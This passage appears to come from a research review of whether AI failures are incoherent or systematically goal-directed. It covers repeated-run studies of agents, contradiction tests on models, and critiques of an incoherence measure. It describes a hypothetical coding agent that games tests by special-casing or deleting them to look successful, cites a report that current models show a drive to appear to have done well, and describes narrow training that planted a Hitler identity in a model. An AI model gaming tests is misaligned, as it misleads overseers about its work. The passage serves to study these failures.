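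Another objection is that the measure counts lack of ability as bias. The small transformers stalled because they could not follow the path any further, and the measure counts this the same as deliberately heading for the wrong place. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) shows a clear case of consistent failure with no sign of a wrong goal. Models that process images had to follow paths and list eight colors in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

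The measure also groups together failures that need different remedies. One reader pointed out that an agent on a long task may never look for a warning, lose track of one it read early on, or understand the warning and go ahead anyway. Repeating the warning just before the risky step should help an agent that lost track of it, but not one that knowingly ignored it.

RobertM also argued that the paper's public summary went beyond the data, especially in its conclusions about superintelligence. The author who conceded the point about the name agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the summary, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, and the team revised it. But he defended extrapolating from small models, because trends in their performance have often continued in much larger ones, and he trusts such measurements more than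 thought experiments. He also argued that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the paper's three comparisons. Those two, the survey and the imitated optimizer, are the weaker comparisons.

### Contradictions on clear questions

Graham and colleagues add that even a coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Most ran with extended reasoning switched off, so this result is weak evidence about long tasks.

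Models with narrow extra training did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, answered "Hitler" as often when users asked "Who am I?" as when they asked who the model was. This counts against the idea that such training simply selects one coherent character. General damage may explain some of the insecure-code model's contradictions, because it also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, but the Hitler model lost none.

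### Scatter and the maximizer model

High incoherence is evidence against an agent that almost never errs in pursuing a wrong goal with one best outcome, but it doesn't rule out a maximizer that makes errors. The softmax agent that looked for the cause of a failed test 82% of the time would do so only 57% of the time if the gap in value shrank from 0.3 to 0.06. If hard problems make the options look closer in value, such an agent's choices will vary more on them, whatever its goal.

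An agent's outputs can also scatter when it achieves its goal perfectly. Suppose the goal of the agent that produced −2, 2, −2 and 2 was to be exactly two units from zero. Every output met that goal, but the agent's incoherence is 1 because the researchers measured distance from their own target. Similarly, a coding agent that aims only to look successful might special-case a test in one run and delete it in another, and so fail different hidden tests each time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively describes a similar tendency in current models, a fairly general drive to appear to have done well, combined with more specific bad habits.

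The results also don't conflict with the finding that larger models have more transitive preferences, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing them about.

### Repeated runs of long agent tasks

Later studies of long tasks have mostly counted successes or compared the paths agents took, so they are not direct replications. They have found both systematic and random failures. In one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of a Claude Sonnet model on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs. But about 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks, and repeated runs of the typical task hardly differed.

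*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared agents' tool use with the strategies common to successful runs. Across 11 model families, an agent's paths varied most on tasks it sometimes solved and less on tasks it always failed, where it tended to repeat the same wrong path. Agents drifted away from the successful strategy gradually, as they would if small errors accumulated. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) focuses more on the first mistake. After making a mistake, agents never recovered in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, which suggests that they often lack the active correction needed to stop errors from accumulating.

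Success rates alone can't distinguish systematic from random failure. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that the original study did not analyze variation between repeated runs. A model could reach 50% by always solving the same half of the tasks, which would give an incoherence of 0 under the pass-or-fail measure, or by solving each task in half of its runs, which would give 0.5. Retrying failed tasks would help only in the second case.
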